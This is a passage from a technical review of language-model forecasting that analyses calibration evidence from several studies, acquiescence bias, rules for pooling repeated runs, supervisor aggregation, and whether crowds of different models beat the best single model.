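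The system's correction is stronger evidence than the examples. Alur and colleagues found that multiplying the log odds of their system's forecasts by 2.27 gave the best Brier score on ForecastBench. This multiplier is roughly the slope in the test above with the intercept fixed at zero, so the uncorrected forecasts were too close to 50% on these questions. But multiplying by 2.27 raises 60% only to 72%. Raising it to 85%, as in their description of the bias, would take a multiplier above 4.

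The same calculation gave 1.72 for human superforecasters, whose training involved no feedback of this kind. Both sets of forecasts are pooled. Each superforecaster forecast is the median of about eight people's forecasts, and each AIA forecast combines ten runs of a model. Pooling can leave a forecast too close to 50% even when the individual forecasts aren't, so neither number shows that the individual forecasts were hedged.

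A more recent system seems to need less correction. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecaster that searches the web and sees the market price for market questions. When Murphy applied Platt scaling to its forecasts for 400 ForecastBench questions, he found no statistically clear overall improvement with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 had shown small gains. If Gemini's slope had been as high as 2.27, scaling should have helped more, so the slope was probably closer to 1. It could still have been above 1 on some kinds of question and below 1 on others.

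Li and colleagues also describe forecasts as hedged in the Polymarket study where models saw only the question. Their evidence is that different models made similar errors. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on newer ones, mostly because of the Claude models. But models can also make similar errors by being overconfident about the same events, so the correlation can't show that they hedge.

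### The case for overconfidence

Nel's 300-question Kalshi study, mentioned earlier, appears to contradict the hedging claim. Nel reports systematic overconfidence in all five models tested, with expected calibration errors from 0.120 to 0.395. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, 40% of them to yes. The models had no search, and the prompt told them to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

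Those calibration errors are mostly unreliable because several models seem to have given a different number from the one requested. Each model had to answer yes or no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the correct answer was yes. A model that answers "no" should give a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once.

| Model | Reported calibration error | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence minus accuracy |
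|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 points |

When GPT-5.2 answered "no" and wrote 95, the 95 was presumably its confidence in "no", but Nel's analysis counts it as a 95% forecast of yes. This explains why only 34% of the events that GPT-5.2 rated above 90 happened. When the model wrote a number above 90, its yes or no answer was wrong 28% of the time.

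The same confusion inflates the Brier scores of every model except Claude. This casts doubt on Nel's finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate, and on the conclusion that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 the worst calibrated of the five. The table mainly shows that GPT-5.2 most consistently reported confidence in its own answer.

This objection doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. The last column of the table compares each model's average confidence in the answer it chose with how often that answer was right, and this comparison is valid however the model read the instruction. All five models were more confident than accurate. Claude's gap could be due to chance, since its accuracy on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, but the other four gaps are more than three standard errors wide. Answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% to 32%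 of the time, depending on the model.

The slope-and-intercept test can be used on Claude's forecasts because Claude gave a number below 50 almost every time it answered "no". Nel publishes the average forecast and the share of yes outcomes in ten bins. Fitting the line to these gives a slope of about 0.48, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.30 to 0.66, and an intercept of about −0.28. On this line, events that Claude gave 90% would happen 68% of the time, and events that it gave 10% would happen 21% of the time. Claude was therefore strongly overconfident, even though it was the best-calibrated model in the study.

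The results Alur and colleagues report without search look even worse. In August 2025 they ran their system on live prediction markets, with and without search, and hid the market prices from it. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The market prices scored 0.111, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Hedging alone can't produce an expected Brier score above 0.25. If an event has an 80% chance, a hedged forecast is above 50% but below 80%. That is closer to the true chance than 50% is, so its expected score is below 0.25. An expected score above 0.25 requires forecasts that are on the wrong side of 50% or much too extreme.

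The system's extremizing step could have made the forecasts too extreme, and Alur and colleagues don't say whether they used it in this test. They left it out of their search comparisons on ForecastBench, where the system scored a respectable 0.123 without search. Their usual setting multiplies the log odds by √3. This can increase a forecast's squared error by at most 35%, which happens when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 72%. So even if they used the step, the forecasts must have scored at least 0.267 before extremizing.

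The strength of this evidence therefore depends on that missing detail. If the step was on, the model's own forecasts could have scored only slightly worse than 0.25, and a difference that small could easily be luck on 64 markets. If it was off, the score of 0.361 is harder to attribute to luck. The standard error is at most 0.060 if the markets were independent, although markets about the same event would make it larger.

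The test was also unusually hard without search. The paper gives two dates for the end of o3's training data, October 2023 and May 2024, both more than a year before the markets closed. Markets that close within days tend to depend on recent news. On 1,750 markets that were still open, the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 30 percentage points without search and 23 with it. Lack of search doesn't always make forecasts useless, though, since the Claude models in Li and colleagues' study beat the base rate when given only the question.

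Results from Prophet Arena, where the prompts include news and market prices, fall between these extremes. The five models that Yang and colleagues feature had calibration errors between 0.041 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.067 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), all smaller than the market's. The errors would be several times larger if the models typically gave 60% to events with an 85% chance.

The model that Alur and colleagues used to illustrate hedging, o3, was the best calibrated of all 23. It often gave forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and these almost always turned out right. Calibration error doesn't distinguish hedging from overconfidence, so o3 could still have a small amount of either. Some of its calibration also comes from the market price in its prompt, since a model can be reasonably well calibrated by staying close to that price.

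### Leaning toward yes

A model can also favour one answer whatever the question. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues asked twelve models 31 Metaculus questions. The outcomes were almost evenly split between yes and no, but the models' average forecast was above 50%. They call this acquiescence, after the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they read.

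Thirty-one questions are too few to establish this from outcomes alone. The share that resolves yes has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so chance might explain the gap between that share and forecasts that average a little over 50%. Asking about both an event and its opposite provides a check that doesn't depend on how the questions resolve.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, do this with 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, businesses and health. They ask a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. Their measure of bias, in percentage points, is

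skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A consistent model scores zero because its two answers add up to 100. Of the 16 models tested, 14 had a positive skew, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews, of −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the two Claude models pessimistic.

Those labels don't fit the formula. Removing the brackets gives P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure swap places. A model that answers 80% for success and 30% for failure has a skew of 10, but so does a pessimistic one that answers 30% for success and 80% for failure. A positive skew means a model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. This is acquiescence, and the study is better evidence for it than for optimism.

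GPT-5.4-mini gave success a probability of about 57% on average and failure about 56%, so both contributed almost equally to its skew of 13 points. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as inflation of both outcomes but still classify the model as optimistic. Claude Sonnet gave success about 43% and failure about 49%. Its answers might be pessimistic, but the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes to check them against.

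When the scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated the number and the skew vanished. A market price in a prompt may remove some of the skew in the same way, though copying a number is much easier than weighing it against news. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asking it to correct for this was less effective. Its average answer fell by 3.6 points, only about a third of its skew.

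Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Some models, including the two largest Llama models, gave many unusable answers before post-training.

These comparisons measure a lean in one direction rather than hedging, so they don't directly test Alur and colleagues' explanation. They do show that post-training can shift a model's stated probabilities in either direction, so it would be surprising if human feedback made models cautious as a general rule.

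The models in Nel's study showed no obvious preference for answering yes. Each answered "yes" less often than events happened. Claude answered "yes" 109 times, while 121 events happened. But its probabilities leaned slightly toward yes, averaging about 44% when 40% of the events happened. The negative intercept in the fit above reflects this.

A large bias in one direction hurts accuracy far more than hedging does. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had chosen itself. These are forecasts of the model's own success rather than of events in the world. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, about as bad as the AIA result without search.

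Most of that score comes from the average forecast being too high. A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, and the average error of 51 points contributes 0.26. The forecasts still contained information, since a problem the model solved had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than one it didn't solve. Most of the forecasts were above 50% and wrong, so extremizing would have made them worse by raising them when they needed to be lowered.

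### Why the findings differ

The amount of evidence is probably the most important difference. For example, a model might answer every question with either 80% or 20%. If the outcome it favours happens 65% of the time without news, the slope is 0.45, which indicates overconfidence. If that outcome happens 90% of the time with a good search engine, the slope is 1.58, which indicates hedging. The slope changes because the model gives the same probabilities regardless of how much evidence it has.

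Real models adjust their probabilities to the evidence, but perhaps not enough. That would explain both the overconfidence in Nel's study, where the models had only the question and its rules, and the hedging in the AIA system, which had an extensive news search. It is also consistent with the small calibration errors in Prophet Arena, though the market prices in the prompts could explain those too. None of these studies fits a slope for the same model on the same questions with and without evidence, so this explanation is a guess.

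Pooling is the other obvious difference between the AIA system and Nel's models, and it works in the same direction. The evidence for a slope of 2.27 comes from combined forecasts, and the evidence for 0.48 from single ones. Even if both systems had used the same model and the same news, the combined forecasts would probably have been closer to 50%.

The wording of the question may also matter. Nel's prompt made the models choose yes or no before giving a number, and most of them then seem to have reported their confidence in that choice. Such confidence tends to be high, as in the question-answering tests described earlier. A prompt that asks only for the probability of an event may produce more cautious answers. Developers who read that models are overconfident may want to check which kind of number the researchers collected.

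How much hedging hurts a model's score also depends on the question set. ForecastBench includes questions like the one about Cielo's record, where the answer is nearly certain and a model loses points mainly by giving a probability too close to 50%. More than a quarter of Nel's questions were about sport, where many contests are close and a confident forecast is often wrong. A single slope fitted to both kinds of question could be near 1 even if the model hedged on the easy ones and was overconfident on the hard ones.

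Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In OptimismBench, the choice of model explained 35% of the variation in skew, compared with 4% for the subject of the scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5's probabilities were skewed toward yes, while those of two larger models from the same company were skewed toward no. A correction fitted to one model could therefore be wrong for its successor.

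A developer can run the test on a system's own resolved forecasts. The 300 questions in Nel's study were enough to estimate Claude's slope to within about 0.18, which is easily precise enough to distinguish strong overconfidence from good calibration. Detecting a slope of 1.1 would take many more questions. The developer should fit the intercept as well as the slope and, where there are enough questions, fit separate lines for forecasts made with and without good evidence.

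## How should repeated forecasts from one model be combined?

A model run ten times on the same question will usually give several different probabilities. Averaging them is simple and improves the Brier score, and few other methods have done much better. Having another model read the forecasts and decide between them has had mixed results.

### Why one model gives different answers

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, because a different word early in the scratchpad can lead to a different argument and a different number. Temperature controls how random this choice is. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) drew five forecasts per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which predicts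 whether company takeovers will go through, also draws five, but at 0.2, which strongly favours the most likely tokens.

The five runs of the merger system all read the same research, typically about 8,000 tokens long, so they can differ only in how they weigh it. Runs that do their own research have more ways to diverge. On the OpenAI question, one run might look for news that the company has hired banks and find reasons to expect a filing, while another looks up the base rate for how long companies usually take to go from a confidential draft to a public filing. Each run's next search then depends on what it has already read. Alur and colleagues attribute the instability of their own runs to missed information, fixation on a wrong base rate and the randomness of the model's output.

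Kevin Murphy followed five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. All five runs started at 50% and fell after their first searches. One dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then jumped to 65% after its searches turned up the order and showed that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 65% for seven steps, until its final answer cut the forecast to 28% on the grounds that the site's maps were fixed images that might take years to update. The other four runs did not take this into account. The five final forecasts averaged 57%, and the question resolved to no.

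A system's design also affects how much its runs vary. Murphy's forecaster keeps a structured summary of its evidence and current probability, which it updates after each search. Adding this summary reduced the typical spread between runs on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but increased it slightly with GPT-5.4.

### What averaging guarantees

Let p₁ to p_K be the forecasts from K runs, p̄ their mean, and o the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

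(1/K) Σ(pₖ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/K) Σ(pₖ − p̄)²,

and since the last term can't be negative, (p̄ − o)² ≤ (1/K) Σ(pₖ − o)².

The first line follows from writing pₖ − o as (pₖ − p̄) + (p̄ − o) and squaring. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. So the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average Brier score of the runs. Murphy proves this with Jensen's inequality and shows that it also holds for the log score. The version above also gives the exact size of the gain, which is the variance of the runs.

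Suppose three runs give probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. If the event happens, the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.091, while the mean forecast, 0.717, scores 0.080. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.524 and 0.514. Averaging the forecasts lowers the Brier score by about 0.01 in both cases.

On a single yes/no question, the average can never beat the best run, because the best run is the one closest to the outcome and the average lies between the highest and lowest runs. On the WorldAtlas question, the average scored 0.325, which was worse than the best run's 0.078 and the 0.25 that an answer of 50% would have scored. Averaging still beat picking one of the five runs at random, by about 0.04. Over many questions, averaging can beat using one run per question, since nobody knows in advance which run will be best.

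Averaging also can't remove an error that all the runs share. Turtel and colleagues use a method that divides forecasting error into three sources. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall, lack of information is a failure to track what will happen, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise that differs from run to run. For example, if ten runs all rely on the same misleading article, averaging them won't correct the error it causes.

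### Choosing a pooling rule

The mean is the usual average. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme forecasts first; Alur and colleagues drop the highest and lowest of ten. The median is the middle forecast, or halfway between the middle two if the number of runs is even. The log-odds mean averages the forecasts on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled log odds = (1/K) Σ ln(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)).

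If a model forecasts 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85 for the same question, the mean is 0.717 and the median is 0.70. The trimmed mean is also 0.70, because removing the highest and lowest forecasts leaves only the middle one. The log odds of the three forecasts are 0.405, 0.847 and 1.735, and their average of 0.996 converts to a probability of 0.730.

These results are close enough that the choice hardly matters. They diverge when one run is near 0 or 1.

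| Three runs | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.717 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.763 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.999 | 0.766 | 0.700 | 0.938 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.01 | 0.437 | 0.600 | 0.247 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When one run goes from 99% to 99.9%, the mean barely moves but the log-odds mean rises by six points. A run that gives exactly 0% or 100% determines the log-odds mean, whatever the other runs give. Murphy's system avoids this by limiting each submitted forecast to between 2% and 98%. The ordinary mean is weak for very unlikely events, where a single less extreme run can multiply the forecast, as the last row shows.

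The guarantee about Brier scores applies only to the arithmetic mean. If the event in the third row doesn't happen, the three runs score 0.616 on average, but their log-odds mean scores worse, at 0.880. If the event in the fourth row doesn't happen, the runs score 0.283 on average, and their median scores worse, at 0.360.

Technical failures affect the log-odds mean less than the ordinary mean. Murphy's software substitutes 50% when a run fails, for example because of a network timeout. If the other four runs give 95%, the failure lowers the ordinary mean to 86% but the log-odds mean only to about 91%. The median stays at 95%. Leaving out failed runs seems simpler.

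The rules for combining forecasts perform about equally well on repeated runs. Alur and colleagues pooled ten runs on 498 ForecastBench questions and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. Murphy found that the log-odds mean did slightly better than the ordinary mean on 400 ForecastBench questions.

The choice between median and mean matters more when pooling people than when pooling runs of one model. On the same 498 questions, Alur and colleagues report that the median of a public survey scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For superforecasters the gap was much smaller, 0.1110 against 0.1123. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median generally did better in pools of thirty people from forecasting tournaments. Some people in a public survey presumably misread the question or answer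 carelessly, whereas runs of one model seldom differ that much.

In Murphy's test, making the pooled forecast more cautious when runs disagreed did not improve on the log-odds mean. The rule he tested moved the forecast closer to 50% when the runs were further apart. He chose its strength by cross-validation, which means fitting the rule on some questions and scoring it on others, and the best strength was zero.

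### How many runs are enough?

If the runs are independent draws with variance v, averaging K of them gives an expected Brier score v/K worse than averaging an unlimited number. Averaging five runs therefore removes 80% of the gap between a single run and unlimited runs, averaging ten removes 90%, and averaging fifteen removes 93%.

Alur and colleagues generated 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, then repeatedly drew smaller groups of those forecasts. The Brier score improved sharply as the group grew from one forecast to five, then only modestly up to fifteen. They settled on ten as a cautious standard.

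On ForecastBench, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten runs improved it by 0.0042, or about 4%. This implies that individual runs typically differed from their average by about seven percentage points. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of GPT-5.1 with search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Averaging ten runs improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a typical difference of about ten points. If a system's runs differ from their average by only three points, as in Murphy's structured version, averaging can improve its score by only about 0.001.

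Each extra run costs little, but the total adds up. Murphy paid about $250 for five runs on each of 400 questions, or roughly 12 cents per run. Given the spread in the first AIA test, doubling from five runs to ten would improve the expected Brier score by about 0.0005. That may be worth paying for in a close tournament, but better evidence will usually improve the score more.

Repeated runs also help measure a system's performance. Alur and colleagues list two scores for single runs on the same 498 questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, presumably because they picked one of the ten runs at random each time. The difference is 40% as large as the gain from averaging. Someone who tests two prompts with one run each could easily mistake a chance difference like this for an improvement.

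Yuan and colleagues used the extra runs to forecast related questions instead of repeating the original. If the original question is whether a candidate will win by at least 5% of the vote, the related questions might be whether she will win by at least 1%, or whether she will fail to win by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately. A smaller model trained for this task then reads all the forecasts and their reasoning and revises the probabilities together.

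This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs of the original question. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Averaging also made the forecasts more coherent. For probabilities that should add up to 100%, it reduced one measure of error by 42%, compared with 86% for the trained model. Yuan and colleagues report that their method was significantly better than each alternative in accuracy, coherence or both, so its advantage in accuracy over plain averaging may not be significant. Their method also needs a set of resolved questions for training, which averaging doesn't.

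### Letting a model merge the forecasts

If only one of ten runs finds the decisive fact, averaging gives that run the same weight as each of the others. A model that read all ten could in principle tell which run found it, and the AIA Forecaster is designed to do this.

The system starts with ten agents, each a copy of OpenAI's o3. Each agent works alone and chooses its next search query after reading the results of the last one. Searching this way scored 0.1140 with the better of two search providers, compared with 0.1174 when each agent had to write three queries at the start. Each agent produces a probability and the reasoning behind it.

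A supervisor, also a language model, then reads the reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two agents using different base rates for the same event. It runs its own searches to settle them, gives a new forecast, and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the system uses the new forecast, and otherwise it keeps the mean of the ten. Finally, the system extremizes the result.

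Alur and colleagues compared this supervisor with simpler alternatives, before the final correction.

| How the ten forecasts become one | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pick a run at random | 0.1182 |
| Take the mean | 0.1140 |
| Ask a model to choose the best run | 0.1191 |
| Ask a model to merge the runs | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The model that chose the best run did no better than picking a run at random, since its score falls between the two figures for a random run. The model that merged the forecasts did somewhat better, but still worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. That would have helped on a question like the WorldAtlas one, where the outlier was right. But an outlier may also be a run that misread an article, and a model that only rereads the arguments has no new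 way to tell the two apart.

In a study by Alur and colleagues, a supervisor that searched again made a more accurate forecast than all ten runs on 3.8% of the questions, which an average of those runs can never do. However, its advantage over the mean was only 0.0015, and they don't report whether that is statistically significant.

Their other results make the supervisor look less useful. On the 1,610 market questions, the full system scored 0.1258, slightly worse than the 0.1242 that the same model scored without a supervisor. In their comparison of final corrections on ForecastBench, the score goes from 0.1140, which is the plain mean's score, to 0.1076, which is the score they report for the full system. If they applied the correction to the plain mean, as those numbers suggest, the supervisor contributed nothing to the headline result.

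Murphy also tried an aggregator modelled on the AIA supervisor. It read the reasoning from every run and could search to resolve disagreements, but in preliminary tests it did worse than the mean. His version did not see the runs' probabilities, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues had a similar failure when they asked an untrained model to reconcile forecasts on related questions. It made the forecasts perfectly coherent but worsened the Brier score by 4%.

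For most developers, the mean or median of five to ten runs is the sensible default. A supervisor model may be worth testing if it can look up new facts and the system ignores its less confident changes. Supervisors that only reread the existing forecasts have so far done worse than simple averaging.

### The claim to match superforecasters

The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). On a later snapshot of the benchmark with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152 (p = 0.09). Superforecasters were slightly ahead on the 76 questions from prediction markets, where the system had access to the market price, at 0.0740 against 0.0753. On the 498 questions, o3 alone scored 0.1221, significantly worse than the full system.

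Metaculus distrusts this result because it comes from a backtest on questions that had already resolved. The searches did return some information from after the cutoff date. When Alur and colleagues asked one search provider about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of July 2024, it returned a July 2025 price taken from a live display on the page.

Alur and colleagues had a language model look for such leaks and estimated that they affected about 1.65% of search results. Removing every result it flagged worsened the Brier score by only 0.0002. Setting the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flags worsened the score by 0.0007. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters, so the leaks the model caught can't explain that lead.

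The leaks it missed are harder to rule out. A manual check of 502 search records found that the model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. It also couldn't detect the subtler hints in search rankings. Leakage can matter a lot when a model exploits it. In the same pipeline, the open model GPT-OSS-120B appeared to beat the market price on the 1,610 market questions, until Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its searches had revealed later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark.

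Metaculus's objection is a good reason not to treat the AIA result as proof that the system matched superforecasters in 2025. The claim is still plausible, because the system did about as well as the market in its small live test, and other systems have since come close to skilled people in live tournaments. But no superforecasters took part in the AIA live test.

### What tournament developers do

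In Metaculus's survey of bot developers from autumn 2025, 86% of prize-winners pooled several forecasts. That figure alone doesn't show that pooling helped them win, since many losing bots may have pooled too. But several developers reported that their results got worse when they cut the number of forecasts per question to save money. Winners also made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. The calls were usually divided among research, forecasting, criticism and pooling.

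Some developers give each run a different persona, such as an economist or a sceptic, hoping to get more varied opinions. One winner called this a mistake. Metaculus tried it in an informal bot in early 2025 and in an unpublished experiment with 30 questions, and found little or no improvement. These tests were small, but arithmetic suggests why personas might not help. If they only spread the forecasts further apart around the same mean, the runs become less accurate on average and the pooled forecast doesn't change. Personas can help only if they move the mean closer to the truth, for instance by leading a run to search for evidence that the others would miss.

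## Does a crowd of different models beat the best one?

A silicon crowd is a group of different language models whose forecasts are pooled. As with repeated runs, the plain average scores at least as well as the members do on average, but beating the best member is much harder. Crowds have done so mainly when researchers chose the combination of models or learned the weights from past outcomes, and some of those results are weaker than they look.

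### Twelve models and 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early test in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model every question three times and took the median of all the answers to each question. They compared this with the median forecast of the people in the tournament, 925 of whom made at least one forecast. They recorded both medians within about two days of each question opening, so the people had little time for research.

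The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.85), but this is weak evidence that the two crowds were equally good. The spread of the scores implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference, so the models could have been anywhere from about 0.07 better than the people to 0.09 worse. The study could easily have missed a gap several times as large as the 0.020 between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

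Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. The crowds passed, but the margin was 0.081, which the researchers acknowledge is wide. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the human forecasters, and so would also have fallen within the margin.

The crowd also did worse than one of its members, GPT-4, which scored 0.15 alone. The twelve models averaged 0.23, and pooling improved on the typical model. GPT-4's lead may have been luck, since the only model that differed significantly from any other was Cohere's Coral, at 0.38. In an earlier study, GPT-4 hadn't significantly beaten a constant forecast of 50%.

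### How a weaker model can help

As with repeated runs, the Brier score of different models' mean forecast equals their average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast therefore beats the best model only if that variance is larger than the gap between the average score and the best model's score.

Suppose a strong model has a Brier score of B₁ and a weaker one has B₂. Let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the weaker model gets a weight of w, then

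pool's score = (1 − w)B₁ + wB₂ − w(1 − w)D.

With equal weights, the pool beats the strong model only if D is more than twice the gap between their scores, B₂ − B₁. If the developer can choose the weight, some positive weight on the weaker model helps whenever D is larger than the gap. When D is smaller than the gap, the best weight on the weaker model is negative, which moves the pool away from that model's forecast.

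For example, suppose the two models score 0.160 and 0.170. The gap is 0.010, so a plain average helps only if their forecasts typically differ by more than 14 percentage points (0.14² is about 0.02). The table shows the results of pairing the strong model with different models. The correlation column gives the average product of the two models' errors, divided by the product of their typical errors.

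| Partner for a model that scores 0.160 | Partner's score | Typical difference | Correlation of errors | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same model | 0.160 | 5 points | 0.99 | 0.159 |
| Weaker model with similar forecasts | 0.170 | 5 points | 0.99 | 0.164 |
| Weaker model with different forecasts | 0.170 | 20 points | 0.88 | 0.155 |

The weaker model in the last row helps more than a second run of the strong model does. All the correlations are high because chance affects every forecaster in the same way. When an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who forecast it sensibly has a large error in the same direction.

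Disagreement between the models helps only if it contains information. If the weaker model's forecasts were just the strong model's forecasts plus random noise, the gap between their scores would equal D on average, and giving the weaker model any positive weight would not help.

### Choosing the mix

A developer who has a budget for five forecasts per question must decide which models should make them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), at the forecasting company Mantic, tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They used 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025 and research they had gathered in advance. The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained on other forecasting questions.

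They drew three forecasts per question from each model, then scored all 101 possible mixes of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best mix had two forecasts from the trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

They also measured how much the score would fall without each model, using the best mix of the remaining ones. On the log-score scale from Wilson's prompt tests, where a 50% forecast scores zero, removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6, and removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was only the third-best model alone, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that one could replace the other.

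The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak. A gain of 1.7 points means raising the probability of the true outcome by about 1.2% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 50.6%. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best mix on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as robust and the sizes of the differences as indicative, but without intervals even the ranking is uncertain.

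The design also favours mixtures in two ways. Aitchison and colleagues report that the best team never gives every place to one model, but their limit of three places per model made that impossible. Their formula also uses each model's average over all three of its forecasts, however many places it has. A team of four models therefore draws on twelve forecasts and a team of two on only six, which smooths the larger team's forecast more.

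### Learned weights

Developers can't always use the strongest model, because it may be too expensive or available only through another company's servers. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models could replace it. They arranged 70 model configurations from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups whose members had all forecast at least 1,000 of the same items. In each group, they identified the forecaster with the best Brier score and tried every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in total.

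They fitted weights for each pair on half of the items and scored the result on the other half. The most successful rule was

forecast = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with a maximum of 1,

where neither weight can be negative but the two needn't add up to 1. A second rule learned weights on the log-odds scale.

| Pooling rule | Groups where at least one pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did so |
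|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

A group counts toward the 11 of 16 if any of its pairs succeeded on the test items. Groups had about 70 pairs on average and up to 136. With so many pairs, one might beat the best model by chance even if every pair were actually slightly worse.

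However, Peng and colleagues also chose the best model by its score on the test items, so luck inflates that score too and makes it harder for the pairs to beat. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the count alone doesn't show which is larger. A fairer test would choose both the pair and the single model on the training half and compare them on the other half.

The last column avoids the problem of choosing the best pair. It shows that a developer who picked two weaker models at random would have fallen short of the best model about 72% of the time with learned weights and 94% of the time with a simple mean. These percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,121 independent tests, because the pairs share models and the groups share forecasters.

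The weights may also correct a lean toward yes, which a developer could do with a single model. Because the weights needn't add up to 1, they can lower every forecast. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 60% into 48%. Weights on the log-odds scale can move forecasts toward or away from 50%, but they can't lower all of them. Weighting on that scale succeeded only slightly more often than the simple mean.

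The calibration results show the same difference. With learned weights on probabilities, 69% of pairs had a calibration error at least as low as the best model's, compared with 26% for learned weights on log odds. In a control experiment by Peng and colleagues, recalibrating individual forecasts did not generally explain the gains. Diversity therefore probably helps, but correcting a bias the models share seems to account for much of the gain.

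The gains were largest on financial questions. The best models there scored between 0.210 and 0.247, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score, so they were easy to beat. On political questions, the best models scored between 0.075 and 0.111, and weaker pairs beat them less often.

The most useful result is that in all 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models came within 5% of the best model's Brier score. In 15 of them, a pair did so even though neither member was within 5% on its own. Adding more models made little difference. At least one team of two weaker models matched or beat the best model in 11 groups, compared with 12 groups for teams of three and 11 for teams of four or five.

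### Fifteen models and the problem of remembered answers

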